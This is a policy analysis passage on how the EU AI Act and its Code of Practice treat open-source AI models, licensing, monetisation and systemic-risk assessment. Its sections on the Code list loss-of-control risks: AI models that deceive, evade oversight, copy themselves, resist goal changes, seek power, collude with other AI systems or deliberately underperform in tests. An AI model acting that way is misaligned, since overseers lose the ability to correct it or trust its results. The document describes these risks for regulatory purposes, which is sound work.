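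The draft that leaked during the last trilogue was worded more generously. Under Article 2 of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the whole Regulation "shall not apply" to models with a free and open-source licence and public weights, architecture and usage information, with some exceptions. Developers of open models would still have to publish a summary of their training data, and those with models in the upper tier would also have to meet that tier's duties. The duty to have a copyright policy was in square brackets, which showed that negotiators had not settled whether it should apply to open models.

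The same draft contained an alternative clause, in the article on general-purpose models, that lifted only that article's duties. The drafters noted that they would delete it if the broader clause in Article 2 survived. When Open Future analysed the deal the following week, it quoted the broader clause, by then without the brackets around copyright.

The final law nevertheless took the narrower approach. Article 53(2) lifts the duties to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the consolidated text of July 2026, marks no changes to that paragraph. Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative, a duty that was not in the December draft's chapter on models.

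The change matters most for duties that the drafters did not think about. Under the December clause, an open developer had only the listed duties, so any duty left off the list did not apply, whereas under the final Act it has every duty except the listed ones. For example, it must cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, which the December clause did not require. That clause also left out the article on notification. Read literally, it would have given the developer of a very powerful open model all the upper tier's duties without requiring it to tell the Commission that the model was in that tier.

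### Open-source AI systems

Article 2 still contains an open-source clause, but it now covers only AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label generated content.

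The clause exempts almost nothing. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act*, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, points out that it covers only minimal-risk systems such as spam filters, on which the Act imposes no duties anyway. An open-source chatbot is therefore subject to the same disclosure duties as ChatGPT.

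Article 25(4) also exempts makers of open-source tools and components from giving written information to companies that use their work in high-risk systems. The exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

### What each kind of provider must do

The table combines the Act's articles on models with the summary in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. "Open" here means the model meets every condition of the exemption, so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence belongs in the "closed" columns, even though anyone can download it.

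| Duty | Open, below the tier | Closed, below the tier | Open, in the tier | Closed, in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
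| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Providers of models below the systemic-risk tier do not have to test them for dangerous capabilities or reduce the risks they find, whether or not the models are open-source. The exemption removes paperwork but does not affect these safety duties, which depend entirely on the tier.

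### Why some duties remain

Under Recital 102, an open model ensures "high levels of transparency" if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, so its developer does not have to document it separately.

This reasoning does not extend to training data, because nobody can recover a list of the books or websites used in training from a model's weights. Recital 104 says that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Developers of open models must therefore have a policy for respecting copyright, including requests by rightsholders not to use their work, and must publish a summary of the training data.

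Few developers were quick to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission issued a six-page template in July 2025, with questions about public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five completed summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it describes as an exhaustive search. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models in the meantime. New models needed a summary straight away, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

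Under Recital 104, openness is not "a sufficient reason" to exempt a model in the systemic-risk tier. Publishing a model's weights gives people information about the model but does not make it safer, and the tier's duties are about safety.

Under Recital 112, which Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, developers should give early notification, especially if they plan an open release, because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" afterwards. After a serious incident, the developer can add a filter to its own service but not to the copies that others have downloaded. The Commission can have a model recalled from the market, but that would not remove those copies either. Developers of open-weight models in the systemic-risk tier therefore have to do most of the useful work before release. Neither the recital nor any article of the Act forbids such releases.

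### Which licences qualify

No article of the Act defines "free and open-source licence". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the Act, argues that this invites them to claim the exemption while holding back parts of the technology or its documentation. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) criticises both possible readings of the term. Under a strict reading, based on the Open Source Initiative's definition, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would not qualify because their developers do not release the training data. A loose reading might let capable and risky models escape scrutiny.

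The choice was less stark than the paper suggested. The Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. The paper also assumed that models without the exemption would face the full duties for systemic risk, but those duties depend on whether a model is in the systemic-risk tier, not on its licence.

The European Commission settled on an interpretation in its July 2025 Guidelines, which is strict about licences and asks for very little about data. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, use it, change it and pass it on, and a licence that withholds any of these rights does not qualify. It may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on similar terms. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

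- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbidding people to redistribute the model
- requiring an additional licence above a certain number of users
- requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A developer can verify its users' identities for safety reasons, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The Commission is less clear about licences that forbid dangerous uses. In one paragraph it rules out any restriction on use apart from those on attribution and sharing. Four paragraphs later it lets developers prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Open-source licences traditionally have to allow use for any purpose, so the Commission is accepting restrictions that the open-source movement does not. Stability AI's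 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, which lists forbidden uses, might qualify if each prohibition passed the Commission's test. Such terms are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

The developer must also publish the weights and enough information about the architecture and usage for others to work with the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish training code, test results or the amount of compute it used.

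### When a free model counts as monetised

A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from a model. Recital 103 excludes any component that its provider offers for a price or monetises in another way, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Using personal data also counts as monetisation, unless it serves only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting a model in an open repository does not count as monetisation. The recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten employees. This does not help a microenterprise that sells to a hospital, because both parties must be that small.

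*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) objected that this wording creates uncertainty about what "open source" means. Companies have long given software away and sold support for it, and a literal reading of the recital would penalise them for doing the same with a model. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed much the same rule in 2022. Such a rule would be awkward for a sector that needs money. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) refers to reports of a "massive funding issue" in open-source generative AI.

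A literal reading would also mean that the exemption helps hardly anyone. The Act's rules on models apply only when someone supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it, so a hobbyist with no commercial purpose is arguably outside them already. The exemption therefore matters mainly to companies that give a model away as part of their business, and most of them hope to earn something from it.

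The Commission avoids this result by asking whether people have to pay. Developers can sell optional support, extensions and even premium versions if the model itself remains free to use. They lose the exemption if users must buy support to get access, commercial users must pay while academics do not, or the model is available only on the developer's own platform behind a paywall or alongside paid advertising. This test answers most of the complaint about support contracts. But the Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still follow the recital's literal wording.

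The Commission is stricter than the recital on personal data. It accepts the collection of personal data only for the model's security, not for compatibility or interoperability. A developer whose download form asks for a name and employer could therefore lose the exemption if it also used the answers for marketing.

University researchers are in a less certain position than hobbyists. Under Parliament's 2023 text, posting open-source components in a public repository did not place them on the market, but the Commission lists uploading a model to a repository as an example of placing it on the market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns computer scientists that an open licence only partly protects them, and that many of them struggle to license their work on GitHub correctly.

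### Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek

Mistral 7B clearly qualifies for the exemption. Mistral published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially, if they keep the legal notices. Mistral also sells access to its models, but this is not monetisation under the Guidelines because nobody has to buy access to use the published weights. The model is also far below the compute threshold. As a French company, Mistral would not have needed a representative anyway, so the exemption relieves it only of preparing the two sets of documentation.

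A company can be open with one model and not with another, as Mistral was with Mistral Large 2. It published the model's weights under a research licence and required a separate licence for commercial use, which fails the Commission's tests on both licensing and monetisation. The failure may not matter, because the model may be in the systemic-risk tier, where Mistral would have all the duties even if the licence passed every test. Osborne cites a list by the research group Epoch AI that puts the model above 10^25 FLOP.

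The licence for Meta's Llama models does not qualify for the exemption, although Meta has called the models open source for years. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs Meta's permission to use it. Few companies are that large, but the Commission lists this kind of user limit as disqualifying. Meta went further with Llama 4 and withheld the licence from people who live in the EU and companies based there. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the compute threshold, so it would not be exempt under any licence. The 70-billion-parameter version used roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so Meta would not have to write the documentation for it if the licence qualified.

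DeepSeek benefits more from the exemption than Mistral does. *Open Source at a Crossroads* notes that the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which is very short and permits almost any use. R1 is below the compute threshold, and DeepSeek published a paper on its design along with the weights. DeepSeek therefore needs neither the two sets of documentation nor a representative in the EU, unless the Commission designates R1 as a systemic-risk model.

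The lack of a representative may be the greater loss for the AI Office. Under Article 54, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the Office's questions. It must also resign, and tell the Office why, if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. DeepSeek still has a duty to cooperate, but without a representative the Office has to deal directly with the company in China and has nobody in Europe to hold to that duty.

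### Are open models less documented?

Paul Keller of Open Future criticized the exemption six days after the December deal, even though his organization had campaigned for years on behalf of open-source developers. He wrote that the tiers alone would have given open-source developers enough leeway. The negotiators had then added an exemption from duties that any well-run open-source project should find easy to meet. As a result, he argued, open models could be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones. He proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for models, but the legislators kept both.

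Keller's position was consistent with the July 2023 paper in which Open Future and its allies offered to accept basic documentation duties for every foundation model. Evidence since then suggests that many projects do not document their work unprompted. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. Most models on the site are small or modified versions of other models, so the figure is weaker evidence about the companies that train large models from scratch.

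A closed provider's documentation is not public. The provider gives it to its customers and, on request, to the AI Office, while anyone can examine an open model directly. But the weights do not reveal some of what the documentation contains, such as test results, training compute and the origin of the data. For an open model, the training summary covers part of the data's origin, and the provider can keep the rest of this information private.

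Compute is the most serious omission, because the systemic-risk tier depends on it. The developer of an open model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP should, according to the Guidelines, track its total, but it does not have to keep the documentation that would let the AI Office easily check the figure. The Office can still ask the developer for information about it.

### Open-washing

Keller also warned that the exemption gave companies a strong incentive to use open licences "while violating their spirit", a practice critics call open-washing. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse proposed judging openness on 14 dimensions, from training data to scientific documentation, instead of by licence alone. They argued in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that a licence-based definition creates "a single pressure point"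 for corporate lobbyists.

Scoring models on 14 scales would describe them more accurately, but it is harder to turn into law. A developer needs to know before release whether it has a duty. The scores can't determine that until someone sets a cutoff, and lobbyists would then concentrate on that cutoff.

The Guidelines closed some of the gaps that worried these critics. For example, a licence with Meta's user limit no longer qualifies for the exemption. The largest gap remains, because developers can keep everything about their training data private except what goes into the summary. The European Open Source AI Index, which also published Liesenfeld's *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (2024), judged in December 2025 that the Mistral 3 family "fails to set a new standard for openness". Mistral released those models under the Apache licence, so any of them below the systemic-risk tier can still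 qualify for the exemption.

But Keller probably overestimated the incentive. To qualify, a company has to let competitors copy, modify and sell its model, and in return it avoids writing two sets of documents. That gives a company little reason to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. Meta, for example, has kept its user limit. Companies have better reasons to call a model open, such as attracting developers, and these would exist without the Act.

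### Hacker's case for restricting open models

Others thought the law regulated open models too lightly. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the exemption for open models up to 10^25 FLOP "questionable" and wanted minimum standards for them from 10^24 FLOP. He recommended banning the publication of weights for "quite highly-performing" models, so that people could use them only through a service run by the provider. He regarded such models as dual-use goods, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its safeguards and might use it for malware or for biological or chemical terrorism.

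Hacker gave a model at 10^23 FLOP as an example of one that nobody should publish. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal of minimum standards for open models at 10^24, because a ban on publication from 10^23 would leave no new open models for those standards to cover. The Commission later chose 10^23 as its indicator for general-purpose models, so a ban at that level would have covered nearly all of them, including Llama 2. Hacker may have had a higher figure in mind.

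Hacker's concern about misuse applies even to capable models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1. But abolishing the exemption would do little to address it. DeepSeek would have to give the AI Office documentation on R1, including the results of any tests it chose to run, but would not have to test whether the model could help with weapons. Addressing Hacker's concern would require legislators to lower the threshold or give every model safety duties, and he asked for both.

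Supporters of open models answer that a ban would also stop outsiders from finding faults. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that openness lets scientists scrutinise these systems and regulators hold providers to account. As a partial solution, Hacker proposed giving vetted researchers a legal right of access to models, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data held by large online platforms. This could work well for checking a company's safety tests, but it would not have helped the reporter who searched Stable Diffusion's training data to explain Lensa's sexualised pictures, unless the law also covered journalists and training data.

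The other main argument for openness is competition, which research access does not promote. A small European company can run an open-weight model on its own computers and retrain it, without depending on an American provider's prices and terms. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) says the Act explicitly affirms the economic benefits of open-source AI. Large companies benefit too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* relays the argument that a large company can use an open release to get outsiders to build on its designs, then use their improvements in its own products for free.

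The disagreement with Hacker is about how much a downloadable model adds to what a malicious person could already do. If it adds little, a ban would sacrifice scrutiny and competition for almost nothing, but if it adds a lot, those benefits would hardly justify a release that nobody can reverse. The Act leaves that judgement to the developer for any model below the systemic-risk tier, whether or not the exemption applies.

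## Drafting and signing the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The Act requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks they must always examine or who should test their models. The negotiators left both questions to a code of practice. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding rules, while Parliament had accepted codes only as a supplement to such rules. Drafting the code reopened several disputes from 2023, and this time the companies formally took part.

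### What a voluntary code does

Under Article 56 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For the most powerful models, a code should identify the types of systemic risk and set out how providers assess and manage them. The Office "may invite" all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and downstream companies "may support the process". In November 2023, MEPs had wanted a larger role for civil society and academics.

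Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have the same legal duties either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the final text reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification written by a European standards body, gets stronger protection because it is presumed to comply with the Act. No such standard for these models existed in 2025, and the drafters described the Code as a bridge until one did.

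A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The AI Office will therefore measure even the alternatives to the Code against it. The Commission also warns that providers that do not sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

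A company can sign only some chapters, but then loses the benefit for the chapters it leaves out. It can withdraw at any time, and an updated Code binds it only if it signs again.

Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the code was not finished by 2 August, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules through implementing acts. For companies that disliked the drafts, the alternative might be binding rules over which they had less influence.

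### The drafters

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the Code who, among other requirements, could have no financial interest in the result. They worked in four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction in 2023, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

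A first consultation received 427 submissions by September 2024. The chairs then presented their work to a plenary of nearly 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, who also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

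The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second five weeks later, on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as final, because the drafters might not have got to them yet. That draft had 21 commitments, many with performance indicators such as the percentage of risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, cut the commitments to 18 and dropped the indicators, some of which the chairs thought companies could game. The drafters missed the May deadline and delivered the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

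### Which risks every provider must assess

The chairs drew up a list of risks that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk tier would have to assess. The first draft listed six, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The list shrank to five in December and four in March.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
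| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed, with election interference as an example | Listed, as distorting people's decisions in ways that cause large-scale harm |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as "loss of human oversight" | Listed, under its original name |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
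| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | Moved to a list for possible consideration |
| Privacy, and sexual images of children or made without consent | Not among the six | On a list of additional risks to consider | On the list for possible consideration |

The final Code kept the four risks of the third draft.

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer oversee or stop a model that acts on its own. It was the most speculative item on the list, but it stayed there through every round, and its description grew. The second draft mentioned models that evade oversight or tend to "deceive", and the third added models that copy themselves or resist changes to their goals. The chairs went back to the original name because stakeholders found it clearer. Automated AI research lost its separate entry but stayed in the description, on the reasoning that a model able to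 do such research could lead to new and dangerous models before safeguards were ready.

In December 2024 the chairs limited the discrimination risk to illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse. In March 2025 they moved it off the mandatory list and grouped it with privacy, freedom of expression and the democratic process as a possible source of systemic risk. They said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the dropped risks serious, but "better addressed" through the Act's rules for AI systems or through other EU laws on data protection and online platforms.

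Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission later that month that the drafters were narrowing a law the legislators had already agreed. Civil-society groups objected too. The critics had a good argument from the text, because Article 3(65) names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and Recital 110 mentions discrimination. But the chairs also had a good argument, because the same article requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate on a large scale.

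The chairs' other argument, that different rules cover discrimination, is less convincing. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that makes a recruitment tool, for example, not to the developer of the model inside it. Leaving discrimination to those rules is open to the objection Lilian Edwards raised in 2021, at least where developers decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of their model.

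The third draft limited developers' choice of which risks to assess. They had to add any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and record their selection in a report to the AI Office. The preamble also stated that a gap in the Code did not release anyone from the legal duty to assess systemic risks. Still, developers would be the first to judge which risks qualified, and they have little reason to add to their own work.

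Under the Code, a developer has to examine whether its model might escape human control, but can conclude that discrimination needs no assessment as a systemic risk. This nearly reverses Parliament's Article 28b, which covered fundamental rights but did not mention loss of control.

Providers complained more about how much work the assessments would take. The second draft would have required them to check every six months whether their safety policies were adequate and whether they were following them. Many stakeholders, providers in particular, called this paperwork with little benefit. The chairs then dropped the check on whether providers were following their policies and made the general review of the policies yearly unless something important changed. They also stopped asking companies to forecast outcomes such as widespread economic damage, and asked them to forecast only when dangerous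 capabilities might arrive.

Another change gave companies more discretion over catastrophic risks. In December, the chairs wanted signatories to define unacceptable levels of risk, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale". In March they removed the scale because it conflicted with letting each company define the levels its own way. Two developers could then find that their models gave the same help to someone making a pathogen, but disagree about whether that was acceptable.

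### Outside evaluation

The negotiators of 2023 had dropped outside testers from the law, and the chairs brought them back through the Code.

The second draft would have required providers to use qualified outside assessors before releasing a model, unless they had the expertise to assess it themselves and could show that it added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. Some respondents to the first draft had wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few competent assessors, that the work might be unnecessary, and that the measure could in effect become a requirement to have models approved before release.

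The chairs answered that they had limited the measure to cases where outside assessment was appropriate, in line with Recital 114 of the Act. A provider would have to report the assessors' results only when it released the model, and it could reject their recommendations if it recorded its disagreement. This largely addresses the worry about pre-approval, because assessors who can only advise cannot stop a release. It also means outside assessment would do little to restrain a company determined to go ahead.

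The third draft normally required outside assessment of every systemic risk a provider had identified. The main exception was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. To use this exception, a provider had to show, among other things, that its model scored no higher on relevant benchmarks and had no additional abilities. The provider also needed enough information about the older model to compare the two. The chairs assumed that a company would have this information for its own models and for fully open-source ones. It usually would not have it for a competitor's closed model, so a company catching up with the leaders might need outside assessors even if its model was weaker than theirs.

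Providers repeated that the field of assessors was immature. The chairs postponed the outside assessment requirement until 2 November 2025 and let providers turn down assessors who would not protect trade secrets. A provider that searched properly and found nobody could continue without an outside assessment, but had to count its absence as an additional source of risk when deciding whether to release. The second draft had only required the provider to explain the absence. The final Code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for providers that could not find an assessor.

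The chairs also wanted outsiders to be able to study models after release. Under the third draft, providers would run a research programme with free access, including to versions without some safeguards, and could not retaliate against researchers who followed the rules. European Commission drafters had first let providers meet this commitment by releasing a model under an open-source licence instead. By March, only a "fully" open release counted, with the training data and code as well as the weights. Mistral and Meta do not publish their training data, so their open-weight releases would not have qualified.

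### Open models and acceptable use

The first two drafts required signatories to have an acceptable-use policy, which tells users what they may not do with a model, and to prohibit uses that infringe copyright. Open-source developers thought they could not meet these requirements. The Open Source Initiative objected in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that an open-source licence has to allow use for any purpose. A developer would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. The Initiative added that such policies are unenforceable on a downloaded model because users can ignore them.

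OpenForum Europe, a think tank that works on open technology, raised two problems after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs together with like-minded organisations. According to OpenForum Europe, the third draft solved both problems by letting a provider answer "none exists" when asked for its acceptable-use policy, and by exempting models under a free and open-source licence from the commitment to prohibit copyright-infringing uses.

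The first problem was smaller than the Initiative suggested. The second draft exempted open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from the transparency part of the Code, which contained the requirement for an acceptable-use policy, so the requirement would have affected open-source developers only if their models were in that tier. The copyright part applied to every model, so the prohibition there could have prevented even a small open project from signing it.

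Closed developers gained from the campaign too. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, a reader asked whether acceptable-use policies had become optional for everyone, and remarked that large companies with closed models would then be very happy. An Initiative staff member confirmed that the policies were now optional for everyone, although the Initiative would have been content with an exemption for open source alone. The staff member, who had previously worked for the EU, claimed to have been "responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act. Cédric O had also moved from government to lobbying on the Act.

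The chairs also made smaller allowances for open-weight models. They removed a requirement to monitor models after retirement, which they thought would be hard to carry out once people had copies. The commitments to protect weights from theft covered only unreleased weights. But the third draft required providers of every open-weight model in the tier to assess systemic risks before release, and it listed "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk.

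### Who signed and who refused

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited all providers to sign and promised them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" in a press release quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission confirmed on 1 August that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, and published the first signatures. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. Bertuzzi reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

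By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. These included all the large developers from the first list, as well as the German image-model company Black Forest Labs. Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, which the European Commission (2025) had named in August 2025, were no longer listed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk and is the most demanding part of the Code. When it signed, the company said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach. Because it refused the parts of the Code that apply to ordinary models, xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. In September 2026 the Commission still listed xAI separately because it had signed only one chapter.

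Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. In a statement on 18 July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected to legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The longer quotation in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* includes his complaint about measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

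Outside evaluation is probably the best example of Kaplan's second complaint. Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not require them to use outside testers. However, Recital 114 mentions independent external testing where appropriate, and a voluntary code can ask for more than the minimum. Meta, which developed Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, stayed outside the Code by refusing to sign, though it could still show compliance in another way.

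Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. So were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which all develop large models in China.

### Mistral signs twice

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code was published, Mistral joined ASML, Philips, Siemens and other European companies in asking Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted to postpone both the duties on high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those on general-purpose models, due within a month. They argued that companies needed time to implement the rules and the EU needed time to simplify them. The heads of 46 companies, forums and associations signed the letter, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

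The companies seeking a delay had a reasonable complaint about timing. The Code was already two months late, and they could hardly prepare to follow a document they had not seen. In June the Commission had been open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Once the Commission published the Code, there was much less justification for a pause. The Commission refused the two-year delay, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* notes, and the duties on models applied from 2 August as planned.

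Mistral was on the list of the code's signatories by 1 August, four weeks after the letter. In the letter, it had asked the Commission to postpone the duties. Once the Commission refused, signing the code was probably the easiest way to meet them. Since Mistral Large 2 may be in the systemic-risk tier, the company might otherwise have had to design its own method of managing systemic risk and defend it to the AI Office. Mistral had behaved similarly in 2023, when it lobbied against rules for models and then called the result manageable.

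Kaplan cited the July letter as evidence that European businesses shared Meta's objections. The companies he named, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, are better known for using AI models than for developing the largest ones. Mistral, the signatory whose position was closest to Meta's, had wanted the same delay but still signed the Code.

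## What the Code requires on catastrophic risk

Article 55 briefly sets out four duties for providers in the systemic-risk tier. The Code's Safety and Security chapter expands these into ten commitments, with detailed measures and four appendices. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them in full. The recitals of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* include the precautionary principle, for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and a principle that the work should be proportionate to the risk. A signatory must complete the whole process at least once before it releases a model, and again if something undermines its earlier conclusions.

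### Writing the framework

A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework covering all its models in the tier. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards a model needs at each level of risk, and when it runs quick tests during development. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

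The company must also state in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

The company also has to assign responsibility for managing these risks. A large company can do this partly by giving the job of monitoring them to an executive who does not run research or product development. At least once a year, the company has to review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The third draft had dropped the second of these checks.

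### The four risks and how companies find others

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model in the tier:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people or increasing the harm they could do
- loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
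- cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them
- harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The appendix describes the causes of loss of control in more detail than those of the other three risks. It lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other AI models on their own. A separate list of possible sources of risk includes collusion with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis from March 2026, notes that such entries closely match the problems of governing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

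Companies also have to look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and a long list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and concentration of power. A company can decide that a risk such as discrimination does not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, but it must describe to the AI Office how it reached that decision.

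In *GPAI Code of Practice*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI welcomed the Code's final text because it no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary. That is true of the search for risks, but only the four listed risks are certain to get a full analysis.

### Tests and estimates

For each risk it has identified, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers information from scientific literature, incident databases and comparisons with other models, and then tests its own model. It uses the results to work out the steps that could lead to harm and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

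The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, fine-tuning it or giving it tools if necessary. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model might be able to answer a question that its safeguards make it refuse. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

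All this must be at least "state of the art", a standard that is demanding only where good methods exist. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, says safety benchmarks for the Code's four risks are still in development.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Under Measure 4.1, the company itself has to define tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain why its criteria keep the risks acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people might get around.

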